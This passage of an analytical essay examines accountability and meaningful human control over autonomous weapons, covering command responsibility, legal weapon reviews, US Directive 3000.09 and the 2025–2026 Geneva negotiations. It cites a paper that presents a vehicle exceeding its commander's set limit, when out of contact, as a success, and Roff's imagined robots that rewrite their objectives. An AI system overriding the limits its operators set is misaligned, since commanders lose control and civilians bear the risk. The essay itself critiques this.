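Criminal law deals most easily with deliberate misuse. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) accepts that a commander or operator would be directly liable if they had the specific intention and the ability to commit crimes with an autonomous weapon, but describes such cases as likely to be rare. Careless use is harder to prosecute, partly because courts have differed on whether recklessness is enough for a war crime.

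Commanders can also be liable indirectly. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, superiors answer for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. In *Command Responsibility and Lethal Autonomous Robots*, Roff (2011) tests the doctrine on an imagined war in 2034 in which several robots rewrite their own objectives and fire on civilians and friendly troops. Human Rights Watch thinks autonomous weapons are enough like soldiers in some ways to make the doctrine relevant.

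The doctrine of command responsibility fits a machine badly because it assumes a subordinate who has committed a crime. A munition cannot form a criminal intention, and its commander cannot punish it. Coupling could still help prosecutors establish what the commander knew. If engineers had warned in writing that the munition attacks airport radars, a commander who sent it past an airport could hardly claim to have been unaware of the danger.

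Prosecutors would rarely have a good case against designers. Human Rights Watch considers it unreasonable in most cases to punish a programmer or manufacturer, who may not have intended or even foreseen the crime. Designers also usually do their work long before the attack, and someone else decides to launch it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci find it more controversial to blame developers than managers or commanders, because developers have less power over such decisions.

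Under coupling, engineers know where the munition will fly and can foresee more of the harm it might cause, which strengthens the case against them if they hide a defect. If they report it, they have a better defence, because the decision to use the weapon anyway belongs to others.

States can be responsible even when no individual is guilty. The Hague Convention of 1907 on land warfare and the First Additional Protocol of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions both make a party to a conflict responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, and liable to pay compensation for violations where appropriate. A state cannot escape responsibility by showing that the knowledge was divided among many officers. State responsibility suits coupling better than other forms of legal responsibility do, because it treats the armed force as part of a single entity.

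State responsibility still requires a violation. If planners took all feasible precautions and the expected harm was proportionate, a strike that kills civilians may break no rule. Victims often have no court where they can sue a foreign state, so they depend on their own government to take up the claim. The records that coupling produces, such as test results, warnings and the approved search area, could show whether there was a violation, but the state that holds them may keep them secret.

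## Is control exercised before launch enough?

Control before launch is probably enough when people confine a weapon to a place where anything it attacks will still be a lawful target at the moment of impact. Writers disagree about how many real missions fit that description, and about whether a supervisor would make the other missions safer. Umbrello concludes that good planning and design can keep a weapon under control while it attacks by itself, and that nobody needs to be watching. The ICRC and Article 36 want someone to be able to intervene during the attack. Other writers say the answer depends on the weapon and the place, or doubt that "meaningful human control" adds anything to what the law already requires.

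### The case for control before launch

Nathan Wood, of Hamburg University of Technology, defends weapons that nobody can guide or override after launch. He borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between a "policy loop", in which people write the rules a weapon will follow, and a "firing loop", in which the weapon applies them. Wood thinks people have meaningful control if they are in the policy loop and understand the weapon well enough to foresee what its rules will lead to.

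His anti-tank weapon recognises targets by radar, sound and ground vibration, which can distinguish a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. Like Kwik's Deployer, the commander can restrict where and when it attacks, for example by launching at night, when farmers are probably indoors but enemy tanks are still in the field. The commander can also require every sensor to agree before an attack, or switch off the vibration sensor on soft ground, where a tank causes little vibration. Staff can load a list of markings that the weapon must not attack.

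Wood compares the remaining risk to the risk a soldier takes by throwing a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing. The soldier does not know who else is inside but still controls the grenade. Nobody watches over an anti-tank mine or a long-range shell when it explodes, either. Wood argues that a legal requirement of direct control over every individual attack, which he calls a "ban in disguise", would rule out missile defences that states have used for decades, and perhaps bombs that scatter several warheads.

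Wood also rejects the tracking condition. Suppose he sets his office thermostat to 72°F and forgets that a visiting colleague will fall ill if the room is cold. The thermostat does not respond to the colleague's needs, but Wood still controls it and has simply used it badly. Likewise, he thinks a weapon need not respond to moral reasons as long as its user does.

Wood and the defenders of tracking partly mean different things by "control". In Wood's sense, a commander who knowingly sends the weapon past a building site full of bulldozers has control of it, though Wood would criticise that commander for failing to distinguish civilian objects from military ones. His argument therefore shows that an unsupervised weapon can be under someone's control, but not that its use is acceptable. He also assumes that armed forces act in good faith, because no rule would restrain those that do not.

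M. L. Cummings, whose Tomahawk experiment Sharkey relied on, would put the decisive human judgement even earlier. She proposes "meaningful human certification", in which people decide whether a weapon has performed well enough in tests to enter service. Testers have an advantage over supervisors because they can repeat a situation thousands of times and see how human crews handle it. But certification is reliable only to the extent that the tests match the mission, so someone still has to keep the weapon within the tested conditions.

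Under Devitt's advance control directives, people authorise a system's actions beforehand. The directives address cases where a person watching the system can contribute little because it reacts faster than people can follow, does almost nothing for long periods, or is one of many operating at once. Staff would prepare a directive using simulations that run at a human pace. They would slow down the simulation of a system that defends a computer network, speed up that of an undersea vehicle's long voyage, and run a simulated swarm through many different dangers to see how its behaviour varies. Devitt does not specify what limits a directive should contain, and leaves open whether autonomous systems are predictable enough for directives to work.

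The medical directives she takes as her model have two features that directives for a weapon would lack. Patients mostly accept risks to themselves, while a commander would be accepting risks to others. And when something happens that a patient did not foresee, a doctor or relative at the bedside can work out what the patient would have wanted.

### Command in place of control

In a separate paper also called *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) want machines to do that interpreting. They start from mission command, the philosophy of many Western armies, in which commanders explain what they want to achieve and how much risk they accept, and leave the method to their subordinates. They think a machine that needs constant oversight loses the speed that makes armed forces want it, and becomes useless when an enemy jams its communications.

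An invented mission illustrates the idea. An uncrewed ground vehicle is taking an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The commander chooses a partly covered route, tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed, and orders it to report back with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the way round it adds 7 per cent. The vehicle reports this, but the message does not get through, so it takes the detour without waiting. The commander receives the news partway through and approves.

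Hepworth and colleagues present this as a success because the vehicle exceeded its limit to serve the commander's larger purpose. That is reasonable for an ambulance, since waiting might kill the patient and the detour adds little danger for anyone else, but it would be alarming in a weapon. If planners limit a munition's search area to keep it away from a school, a munition that relaxes that limit whenever it loses contact removes the restriction that made the launch acceptable.

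Wood's defence depends on limits that hold after launch, so it does not support a weapon with this much discretion. An army could combine the two ideas by letting a weapon relax some limits, such as those on its speed or route, but the limits on area, duration and types of target would have to stay fixed.

### The case for a person who can intervene

Article 36 set out three elements of meaningful human control in its 2013 report, according to the Modern War Institute. The people responsible for an attack need adequate information about the target, its surroundings and the weapon's effects. An operator must take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the results. In 2021, as Devitt summarises it, the ICRC demanded effective human supervision with timely intervention and deactivation. A weapon that attacks by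 itself while an operator watches with a working abort button could meet the ICRC's demand for supervision, but not Article 36's requirement that an operator start the attack.

In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), Daniele Amoroso, a professor of international law, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher of technology, argued persuasively for keeping a person involved. They criticised the Dutch government's view that commanders can exercise enough control while planning. They accepted that this might work for a known target in a well-mapped place. But a state owes civilians care throughout an attack, and it cannot respond to anything new once it has launched a weapon that nobody can influence. For instance, an enemy might move a radar from open country to a site beside a hospital while the munition is circling.

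They also point out that software and people make different kinds of mistakes. In tests designed to fool it, image-recognition software has mistaken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles, errors a person looking at the same picture would easily notice. So even if a weapon makes fewer mistakes than soldiers on average, a person might still prevent some of its mistakes. This seems the best reason to want a supervisor for an accurate weapon, though it holds only if the supervisor sees the picture and has time to look at it.

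The philosopher Susanne Burri disagrees that the commander needs to stay involved. In Amoroso and Tamburrini's account of her view, a conscientious commander uses an autonomous weapon only where she can identify conditions sufficient to make its attacks permissible, and is responsible if she uses it anywhere else. They reply that she would need to know a great deal, because she has to be confident that the real battlefield resembles the one she expects.

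### Rules that vary with the weapon and the place

Amoroso and Tamburrini think that no single level of control suits every weapon. In each case, they want human control to prevent a malfunction from harming civilians, keep someone criminally responsible for unlawful attacks, and ensure that a moral agent makes decisions about people's lives. Their if-then rules set the level on Sharkey's scale that each use of a weapon requires to meet these aims.

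One of their rules says that if a weapon only defends against objects and operates in a sufficiently structured setting, a person must supervise its choice of targets and be able to override it (level 4). A Phalanx gun on a warship far from land meets both conditions. If the ship sails into a strait with airliners overhead, the gun is still defensive, but the setting may no longer be structured enough. If it is not, the default applies and a person has to choose each target (level 1 or 2), though a missile might arrive before anyone has chosen. The rule does not specify how much air traffic is too much, so states would have to settle that before a captain could apply the rule.

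The table applies their approach to four weapons.

| Weapon and use | What matters | Control required |
|---|---|---|
| Gun that defends a ship from missiles on the open sea | Defensive, attacks only objects, structured setting | Level 4: a person supervises and can veto |
| Weapon sent to a compound that planners chose | People have already chosen the target | Level 3: a person confirms that nothing relevant has changed |
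| Sentry gun facing people in an area with no civilians | Human targets, structured setting | Level 3: a person approves each attack and checks for surrender |
| Radar-hunting munition that circles for hours | Offensive, searches for its own targets | Level 1 or 2: a person chooses the target |

The first three are exceptions, which states could use only after agreeing on them. Sharkey considers levels 3 and 4 unacceptable, so Amoroso and Tamburrini are more permissive than he is. But their default is stricter than the ICRC's proposal, which bans certain types of autonomous weapon and allows the rest under constraints. For a new weapon that no treaty mentions, Amoroso and Tamburrini would require level 1 or 2 until states agreed otherwise. This stops a state from deciding alone that its new weapon is safe, but it may also keep a harmless defensive system out of use for years while diplomats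 negotiate.

Amoroso and Tamburrini reject level 5, at which a weapon attacks with no further human involvement, even when planners have limited its area and time. They make an exception when the limits are so tight that each choice of target clearly traces back to a person. For example, someone might fire a salvo of missiles at a particular line of enemy tanks. The missiles divide the tanks among themselves, but the person has chosen to destroy that line. Britain's Brimstone missile has a mode in which it searches for targets inside a "kill box" that an operator has drawn. Amoroso and Tamburrini consider this a borderline case but would not allow it, because the missile chooses the targets.

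They add that the Royal Air Force (RAF) once had a version of Brimstone with only this autonomous mode. That mode conflicted with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the RAF had the missiles modified to let a person select the target with a laser. The RAF found the mode unsuitable for that campaign, but it may still have been lawful, since armed forces often write rules of engagement that are stricter than the law.

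Wood would probably accept the kill box if the operator knew what was in it. Yet he and the two Italians are closer than their conclusions suggest. He agrees that loose limits can make an attack irresponsible, and they agree that a supervisor can be unnecessary when the limits are very tight. Much of their disagreement is over how tight the limits must be and who must prove that a particular weapon is safe enough.

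### Does the concept add anything to the law?

Lena Trabucco, a legal scholar writing for the Modern War Institute, doubts that Article 36's three elements amount to a distinct standard. The law of armed conflict requires armed forces to use any weapon lawfully but does not explicitly require human control, and she sees little to suggest a further duty if a weapon passes a legal review. The first element repeats an existing obligation, because commanders must already gather information about a target. The second, a positive action by an operator, does add a requirement, but it gives up the speed that is a main reason for using an autonomous weapon. The third concerns what happens after an attack and has no effect on how the weapon performs.

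She wants to keep the concept and to look for human judgement throughout a weapon's life, including in the decision to use it in a particular environment.

Trabucco's objection to the first element is sound, but a specific rule can be useful even when a general duty already covers the same conduct. States wrote separate restrictions on mines, for example, even though the duty to distinguish civilians from soldiers already applied to them. Accountability can also influence an attack before it happens, because an officer who expects to answer for a strike has a reason to choose a smaller search area. Trabucco's view would be harder to defend if weapons that had passed legal review kept hitting civilians in situations where a supervisor could have stopped them. If reviews reliably kept weapons out of such situations, advocates of a new rule would have to explain why it was needed.

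### How long does a commander's judgement stay true?

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich has a definition that helps to explain why predictability matters. On his account, as Amoroso and Tamburrini report it, a commander controls whether an outcome *x* occurs if there is an order for which both of these hold:

- If the commander gave the order, *x* would occur in all relevantly similar situations.
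- If the commander did not give the order, *x* would not occur in any of them.

The outcome may be a probability, such as a 95 per cent chance of hitting only military radars. A commander can therefore control an unreliable weapon if its reliability is known and stable. The difficulty is knowing whether situations are "relevantly similar". An order that produces the right result over an empty valley may produce a different one after a convoy of refugees arrives, and the commander may not know that the situation has changed.

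An invented example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose that staff confirm that a search area is free of civilians at launch, and that civilian vehicles then enter it at random, on average once every five hours. The chance that at least one has entered after *t* hours is:

1 − e^(−*t*/5)

This chance is about 3 per cent after ten minutes and about 18 per cent after an hour. Israel's Harpy NG, a newer version of the radar-hunting munition, can circle for up to nine hours, which raises the chance to about 83 per cent. Over a stretch of sea that a civilian vessel enters once every 500 hours, the chance after nine hours is about 2 per cent. The weapon and the care that staff took before launch are the same in each case.

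Both sides tend to choose examples that suit their case. Wood's commander sends a weapon to a known grid square at night, while Amoroso and Tamburrini worry about a munition that spends hours above a changing battlefield. The formula also understates the risk of long flights in one respect, because it treats arrivals as random. An enemy who knows the munition is overhead may deliberately move a radar close to civilians.

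Armed forces could measure how long such judgements stay accurate. After each mission or exercise, staff could record whether the facts in the pre-launch assessment were still true when the weapon struck. If they nearly always were, even on flights of several hours over land, the case for requiring supervision would be much weaker. If assessments often went out of date within minutes, Wood's argument would hold only for short flights and very empty places.

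### Can a supervisor intervene in time?

A supervisor can make up for an out-of-date assessment only by noticing the change and acting on it. In the same example, if a supervisor watching the hour-long flight has a probability *c* of spotting an arriving vehicle and holding fire, the chance that a vehicle arrives and the supervisor misses it is roughly 0.18 × (1 − *c*). To make this flight as safe as an unsupervised one of ten minutes, *c* would have to be about 0.82. A supervisor who catches half the arrivals reduces the risk, but by less than shortening the flight to ten minutes would.

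Experiments on automation bias, such as Cummings's, give some reason to doubt that supervisors do this well. Researchers have also found the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, in which people become warier of software as the stakes rise. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked which tendency is stronger in national security decisions, and expected the answer to depend on how much people know about AI.

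Horowitz and Kahn preregistered their hypotheses and gave an identification task to a representative sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries. They varied whether a human or an AI system assisted the participants, and whether they described the assistant as highly competent or less so. They found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. People with a little more knowledge were prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task, people's general trust in AI and the description of the assistant also made a difference.

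This suggests that a short course on AI could make operators worse supervisors by giving them confidence without much understanding. But the participants were members of the public answering a survey, not trained crews who might die if they hesitated. The study also appeared in its final form in 2024, and many more people have used AI since then, so the level of knowledge at which people begin to trust it too much may have shifted. Its results therefore do not give a value of *c* for a trained crew supervising a weapon today.

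The operator's job creates other difficulties. Trabucco observes that an operator may react differently to a 95 per cent chance that a target is hostile than to a 5 per cent chance that it is not, although the two mean the same thing. She also points out that people struggle to keep up when events move quickly and to stay alert when nothing happens. Devitt mentions that boredom could be reduced by condensing the uneventful hours into a log and alerting a person only when something changes. This works only if the software can tell which changes matter, and a munition that mistakes an airport radar for a military one may not trigger an alert.

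The political theorist Elke Schwarz doubts that better screens or training would solve the problem. In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, she objects to treating such weapons as passive tools. The software selects what an operator sees and sets the speed, which shapes what the operator thinks there is to decide. One of her examples is ATLAS, a US Army project to help ground vehicles acquire, identify and engage targets three times faster than crews can manually. The software lists "objects of interest", and a person chooses among them.

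ATLAS is nominally at level 2, which Amoroso and Tamburrini count among the safest. But if the crew has only two seconds to choose from the list, the level alone guarantees very little. Amoroso and Tamburrini anticipate part of this problem by asking for training and for weapons whose choices can be explained. However, *Filling the Empty Box* (2019), an earlier version of their proposal, acknowledged that designers could not yet make the choices of advanced learned software explainable enough.

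Wood uses the same weakness to defend unsupervised weapons. He thinks people who approve a computer's recommendations often hand their judgement over to it, which he calls "will-offloading". Someone who sets up an autonomous weapon, he argues, has to think through targets, bystanders and limits in advance, so the weapon extends that person's will. On this view, an officer who approves a hundred suggested strikes may have less control than one who carefully plans a single unsupervised flight.

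This is a good argument against assuming that a person in the loop is in control. But planners can also defer to software. If it proposes the search area and predicts the civilian traffic, a tired staff officer may accept both without checking, and the flight will then be neither carefully planned nor supervised.

The downing of the Tornado in 2003 partly supports both sides. The Patriot crew's power to hold fire did not prevent it, but a better-informed crew might have waited long enough for the software to correct itself.

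A direct comparison would be more informative than survey experiments or old accidents. Trained crews could run the same simulated missions with the same munition, some with tight limits and no link to a supervisor, others with wider limits and a supervisor who could intervene. Researchers would count the wrongful attacks and the lawful attacks that supervisors called off by mistake. If supervisors prevented few wrongful attacks, the ICRC would have less reason to rely on a power to intervene, and might ask instead for tighter limits or for a person to choose every target. If supervisors prevented most of them, Wood could still maintain that a weapon without a supervisor is under control, but a commander who chose not to use a working link would find it hard to claim that they had taken every feasible precaution.

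### Would an accurate weapon still wrong its targets?

Some people would object to autonomous weapons even if the weapons never hit a civilian. In Sparrow's view, one person may kill another in war only in a way that acknowledges the other as a person. When a weapon selects a soldier, nobody has decided that this soldier should die, and Sparrow finds this "profoundly disrespectful". Amoroso and Tamburrini add that the soldier loses any chance to appeal to the humanity of someone on the other side.

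Burri answers that a robot following its program is no more disrespectful to its target than a lion is to the animal it hunts. Amoroso and Tamburrini think this comparison reduces a decision about a life to a check on whether the target is legitimate. A soldier can recognise a lawful target and still choose to spare it, as Scharre's sniper team did with the girl herding goats. Wood instead answers that the weapon decides nothing. A commander who orders the destruction of every armoured vehicle in a grid square has decided on each attack, even without knowing how many vehicles are there.

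Wood's reply identifies someone who made the decision, but it does not show that anyone considered the particular people who died. But the same is true of much ordinary warfare. Gunners shell positions they cannot see, and Ekelhof's pilot bombed a compound through cloud. If respect requires someone to consider each victim individually, these attacks fail the test too. If it requires only that a person decided on the attack for good reasons, a carefully planned autonomous strike might pass. Defenders of the objection need a standard between the two, perhaps that someone must have made a judgment about attacking these people in this place. That standard would permit the strike on the compound but forbid a weapon that searches for anyone who looks like a soldier.

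The ICRC reaches a similar conclusion about weapons that target people, but not only on grounds of dignity. It doubts that they could reliably spare wounded or surrendering soldiers, and it warned in August 2026 that police forces might adopt them and that armed groups or criminals might obtain or modify them. Better sensors could reduce the danger to surrendering soldiers, but they might also make the weapons more attractive to police, armed groups and criminals.

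The ICRC's proposed ban covers weapons that people trigger by their presence, or whose target profile represents people. It would not cover a weapon that targets crewed tanks. Amoroso and Tamburrini group occupied vehicles and buildings with human targets. This fits the dignity objection better, because tank crews are people just as much as soldiers on foot are.

Counting wrongful attacks could not settle this part of the dispute. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has suggested that future weapons might cause fewer deaths than soldiers do, partly because they would not act out of fear or anger. Someone who accepts the dignity objection can agree with him and still think that a machine should not select a person to kill, but would have to weigh the objection against the civilian lives that a more accurate weapon might spare.

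## Which level do national and international rules address?

Most international rules address the operational level by restricting how armed forces may use a weapon. They affect designers mainly through the legal review that a state conducts before a weapon enters service. A United States directive goes further by requiring testers to check whether a weapon stays within the limits its commander intended. In September 2026, states in Geneva argued over what a future agreement should require of designers. According to Human Rights Watch, they removed the references to design and development from the final text.

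### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that is studying, developing, acquiring or adopting a new weapon to determine whether using it would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The state's lawyers therefore examine the design before anyone plans a mission with it, but they judge the design by how people would use the weapon.

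Lawyers reviewing the radar-hunting munition would need test results from the engineers and a description of the likely missions from military staff. They might conclude that armed forces may use it against warships' radars on the open sea but not near airfields. A thorough review could do much of what Umbrello wants, because the lawyers would combine both kinds of information and set limits on use that account for the design's limits.

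The duty has gaps. A munition that is lawful in only one kind of place can still pass review, and Article 36 does not oblige its maker to add the settings commanders would need to use it elsewhere. Each state reviews its own weapons and does not have to publish the results. Neither the United States nor Turkey is a party to the Protocol, though the United States reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. The United Nations transcript of 4 September 2026 records Turkey insisting that each state should conduct reviews according to its own obligations.

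A review also goes out of date when programmers change the software. The draft from the GGE on LAWS, the group of experts in Geneva, as it stood on 18 December 2025, called on states to review later changes that significantly alter how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or its expected effects. Somebody still has to notice that a change is significant, and the programmers whose incomplete change to Patriot's clock conversion led to the failure at Dhahran may well have considered it a small correction.

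The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the meeting on 2 September, shows that states disagreed about this provision. Russia wanted to delete it because it thought any legal review already includes such changes. Pakistan wanted to keep it and considered it more important for autonomous weapons than for any earlier kind of weapon.

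### The American directive

The US Department of Defense revised Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in January 2023. The revised directive requires designers to build autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. Senior officials must approve most of these weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding.

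Testers have to check that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts to it, and that it completes its attacks within the time and area its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off the attack or get further instructions from the operator.

This turns part of a commander's intention into something engineers can test. Suppose an officer limits the munition to ten minutes over a five-by-five-kilometre square. Testers could fly it in strong winds, jam its satellite signal and place decoys just outside the boundary, then count how often it left the square or stayed in the air too long. Such tests might have caught the software error in the hypothetical case where careful staff launched a munition that exceeded both its limits.

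Time and area are the easier part of an officer's intent. The officer also intends the weapon to hit an air-defence battery and not an airport, but the directive sets no numerical limit on how often a weapon may confuse the two. It does not specify how much human judgement is "appropriate", or require a person to approve each attack.

The directive is one department's internal policy, so it binds no other state, and a later administration can rewrite it. Sari (2026), in a paper on how autonomous weapons select targets, cites the version of 25 January 2023, which suggests that the department had not replaced that version by 2026.

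### The Geneva draft of December 2025

States gave the Geneva experts a mandate to formulate, by consensus, elements of a possible agreement, and left open whether it would be binding. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group from 2024 to 2026, revised a "rolling text" as discussions went on. The table sorts the main measures in the December 2025 version by level.

| Measure | Level | Example for the radar-hunting munition |
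|---|---|---|
| Limit the types of target, duration, area and number of attacks | Operational | An officer allows one attack within ten minutes |
| Keep the weapon inside a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects | Operational | Staff choose an area without airfields |
| Have a person assess the legal obligations | Operational | A commander considers the lawyers' advice before the launch |
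| Prevent the weapon from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention | Design | The software cannot widen its own search area |
| Make sure people can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it destroys or disables itself | Design | The munition destroys itself after an hour |
| Provide understandable interfaces | Design | A screen lists the radars it will attack |
| Reduce unintended bias, including in data sets | Design | Engineers add civilian signals that were missing from the data |
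| Test the weapon, including in realistic simulations | Both | Planners tell testers which radars to simulate |
| Train and instruct the people who command and operate it | Both | Engineers' test results go into the training course |
| Review new weapons and significant changes to them | Both | Lawyers compare the test results with the planned missions |
| Take the rules into account in "design, development, and use" | Both | Engineers add the settings that officers will need |

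The draft also called for human judgement and control across the whole life cycle of a weapon.

Some of the operational measures depend on design, as Kwik's account implied, since an officer can limit the munition to a single attack only if engineers have provided that setting. Other measures leave engineers much more freedom. The draft joined deactivation and self-destruction with "and/or", so a munition that destroys itself after an hour would comply even if nobody could call it off sooner. The word "significantly" is also open to interpretation. It would probably rule out a munition doubling its search area, but perhaps not following a vehicle 200 metres past the boundary.

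None of the limits included a figure. According to the United Nations transcript of 1 September 2026, the ICRC told delegates that every autonomous weapon needs all the measures on human judgement and control, though the details will vary. Canada thought states should be able to choose measures to suit the circumstances, and did not regard the measures as cumulative obligations. On Canada's reading, a state might omit a limit on duration because it had already set a tight limit on area. This would make little difference for a munition over an empty stretch of sea, but over land a small area can become dangerous if the weapon stays long enough, as the earlier example of arriving vehicles showed.

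Testing, training and instructions pass knowledge from engineers to the people who use a weapon, but the draft did much less to pass knowledge back. Although testers need some knowledge of real missions to simulate them, only the clause on "design, development, and use" directly required states to consider the rules on use while engineers were still designing the weapon. This duty was weak because a team can consider a rule and still build a weapon that makes the rule hard to follow. But it was the closest the draft came to having planners advise engineers, as Umbrello proposes.

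The group had already agreed on many of the other measures three years earlier. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023), it agreed that states should comply with the law throughout a weapon's life cycle, limit the weapon's targets, duration and scope, and train its operators.

### What states mean by judgement and control

The December draft called the human role "context-appropriate human judgement and control". States disagreed about which level these words refer to. *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS* (Varella, 2025) records their positions at an online meeting that May. Australia used "control" for measures that determine a weapon's effects, including those taken in design, development and testing, and "judgement" for commanders' decisions, such as whether to use the weapon in a particular operation.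 South Africa used "control" for direct operation of the weapon during targeting, and "judgement" for the higher decision about when and how to deploy it. Australia's definition of control therefore covers testing the munition's software, which South Africa's hardly does.

The United States opposed the phrase partly because states interpreted such terms differently. It also denied that the law separately requires human control, and wanted the group to write down existing duties and specific measures instead. Article 36 answered that the phrase was only shorthand, and that the draft's more specific rules gave it substance. South Korea suggested adding a footnote or a page of explanation. The American objection to the phrase was reasonable, since an engineer cannot build something "context-appropriate" without knowing the context. But it was also a reason to make the specific measures, including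 those for designers, as clear as possible.

States also disagreed about when people must exercise control. Germany expected this to happen mostly before the weapon selects a target. France held that people exercise control when they develop and program the system and set the limits of its mission, but it also wanted operators to monitor the system's reliability and sometimes to be able to deactivate it. Human Rights Watch replied that people should exercise control at the time of the attack, because a person has to weigh civilian harm against military advantage in a situation that may change quickly.

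The same disagreement returned in September 2026. Ireland proposed that people should remain able to act on their judgement for as long as the weapon is operating. Singapore objected that this seemed to demand constant control. It considered such control contradictory for an autonomous weapon and impossible for an air-defence system facing a threat only seconds away. Even the ICRC accepted that the law does not necessarily require direct control of the weapon, as long as people control its effects in the particular attack.

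Israel said that people can exercise judgement through the design of a system, its operating limits, the planning of a mission and the decision to activate it. It welcomed a change in the draft from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement", because people could easily read the older wording as a demand for continuous supervision. The United Kingdom also supported the new order and described human mechanisms as only one part of the controls that lawful use may require. In its statement to the group's final session, Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted the word "human" attached to both nouns.

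The change affects where control may be located, because if the word "human" applies only to judgement, a geofence or an automatic time limit can count as control. That fits Umbrello's account, but it also makes the quality of the geofence more important. A state that relies on design instead of a supervisor has a stronger reason to accept duties on designers than one that keeps a person watching every flight.

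### Arguments over design duties

At the 2025 consultation, Russia listed several alternatives to direct control, including limits on targets, duration and area, and testing in real operational environments, but it wanted each state to choose its own methods. On 2 September 2026, it asked the group to delete the clause on design, development and use, calling it superfluous because the paragraph on legal review already covered the stages of a weapon's development.

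The two provisions only partly overlap. A legal review establishes whether people could use the munition lawfully. If nobody can shorten its nine-hour flight, it might still pass, because a flight of that length is lawful over some empty seas. The other rules call for limits on duration, so engineers who took them into account would have included a way to shorten the flight. The review might lead lawyers to ask for such a setting, but Article 36 does not oblige them to.

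By September, the draft also required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. These words were absent from the December version. Stop Killer Robots, an alliance of campaign groups, welcomed their return and said they were central to achieving meaningful human control. Russia objected that nobody had explained what the words meant or how states would apply them, though it offered to help define them.

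Pakistan explained them by what each contributes:

- If a weapon is predictable, people can anticipate the effects of an attack.
- If it is reliable, it behaves that way consistently, so their judgement holds for the next attack too.
- If it is traceable and explainable, investigators can later establish what happened and hold individuals accountable.

Pakistan concluded that without predictability and reliability, the draft's demands for human judgement before an attack and accountability after it could not be met in practice. The ICRC also considered both qualities essential to meaningful human control. A weapon with both qualities may still be consistently wrong, but Himmelreich's definition implied that a commander can control a weapon whose errors are known and stable.

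Russia was right that the terms needed definitions, especially "explainable". An engineer might take it to mean that someone can follow every calculation behind an attack, while an officer might be satisfied with knowing which signal triggered it. Machine-learning software could meet the officer's standard but not the engineer's. Predictability is easier to specify. States could require makers to report error rates for each type of target, along with the test conditions, as in the civilian radar example.

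In den Bosch explained that the drafters had changed the testing clause over time so that testing would take place in simulations rather than on battlefields. This protects civilians from unfinished weapons, but a simulation includes only the conditions its makers thought of. The interference between several Patriot radars in 2003 might not have appeared in one. Trials with real equipment on a closed range would be a sensible addition.

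The United States objected mainly on legal grounds, arguing that some paragraphs misstated the law of armed conflict or went beyond the group's mandate. One of these paragraphs prohibited the use of weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. The United States could accept the ideas of anticipating and limiting effects, but not a new prohibition on something it thought the law already prohibited. Stop Killer Robots wanted rules that did more than restate existing law.

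In its statement of 4 September, Turkey said that nothing in the report should affect legitimate research and development, or require states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. A state can protect all of these and still test its weapons properly. But if other states cannot see the code or the data, they have to trust that the tests took place and that the results were good.

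On 3 September, In den Bosch removed another provision that would have affected makers. Under the December draft, states were not to manufacture, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that they could not use lawfully, except for training and for developing countermeasures. According to the United Nations transcript, he dropped the provision because some delegations thought "shall" sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken existing obligations. Austria, Brazil, New Zealand and several others regretted its removal. Armenia had wanted the text to cover the transfer of such weapons and the risk of their ending up in the wrong hands.

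### The report adopted in September

The delegates were due to finish on Friday 4 September. With work still to do that evening, In den Bosch suggested that they "stop the clock" and meet again at 7.30. This is why official statements date the report's adoption to 4 September, although Human Rights Watch reports that the meeting ended early the next morning. The states present adopted the report by consensus.

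Human Rights Watch says that Russia, the United States and others weakened the text. By its account, the final version:

- removes the references to design and development
- removes predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability
- cuts the reference to ethical considerations
- refers only to international humanitarian law, where earlier drafts covered international law as a whole

States noticed the losses too, not only Human Rights Watch, which has a reason to emphasise them because it campaigns for a treaty. Chile had already complained on 3 September that explainability no longer had the same standing as the other three qualities, according to the United Nations transcript. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, records Austria's complaint that a few delegations had brought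 fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone.

If Human Rights Watch is right, the December draft did not use the four terms either, so their absence does not make the adopted report weaker than the draft. The report is weaker because it omits the draft's clause on design, development and use, the provision on manufacture, and a reference to ethical considerations.

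Statements from around the time of the adoption give some idea of which duties on designers survived. Hours before the adoption, which took place without a vote, Turkey referred to a paragraph on legal reviews that used the word "must" and to a measure on mission parameters, which it read as allowing a weapon to navigate and protect itself within limits that a person had authorised. At the preparatory meeting, In den Bosch said that the report included measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life cycle. He said these rested on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and its expected effects in different circumstances.

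Engineers therefore still have work to do under the report, but mostly because lawyers, commanders and operators depend on it. Lawyers need test results for a review, and officers need an account of what the weapon will probably do. This duty is less direct than a duty to build in the settings that officers will need.

The requirement about understanding also became easier to satisfy during the last week. In den Bosch explained on 3 September that it is difficult to ensure that people understand a weapon, so the draft would instead ensure that they can understand it. A clear manual might meet the new standard even if no officer read it. The warning that officials sent to Patriot crews before Dhahran would meet neither the old standard nor the new one, because it did not specify how long they could safely run the system.

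### What a weapon is capable of

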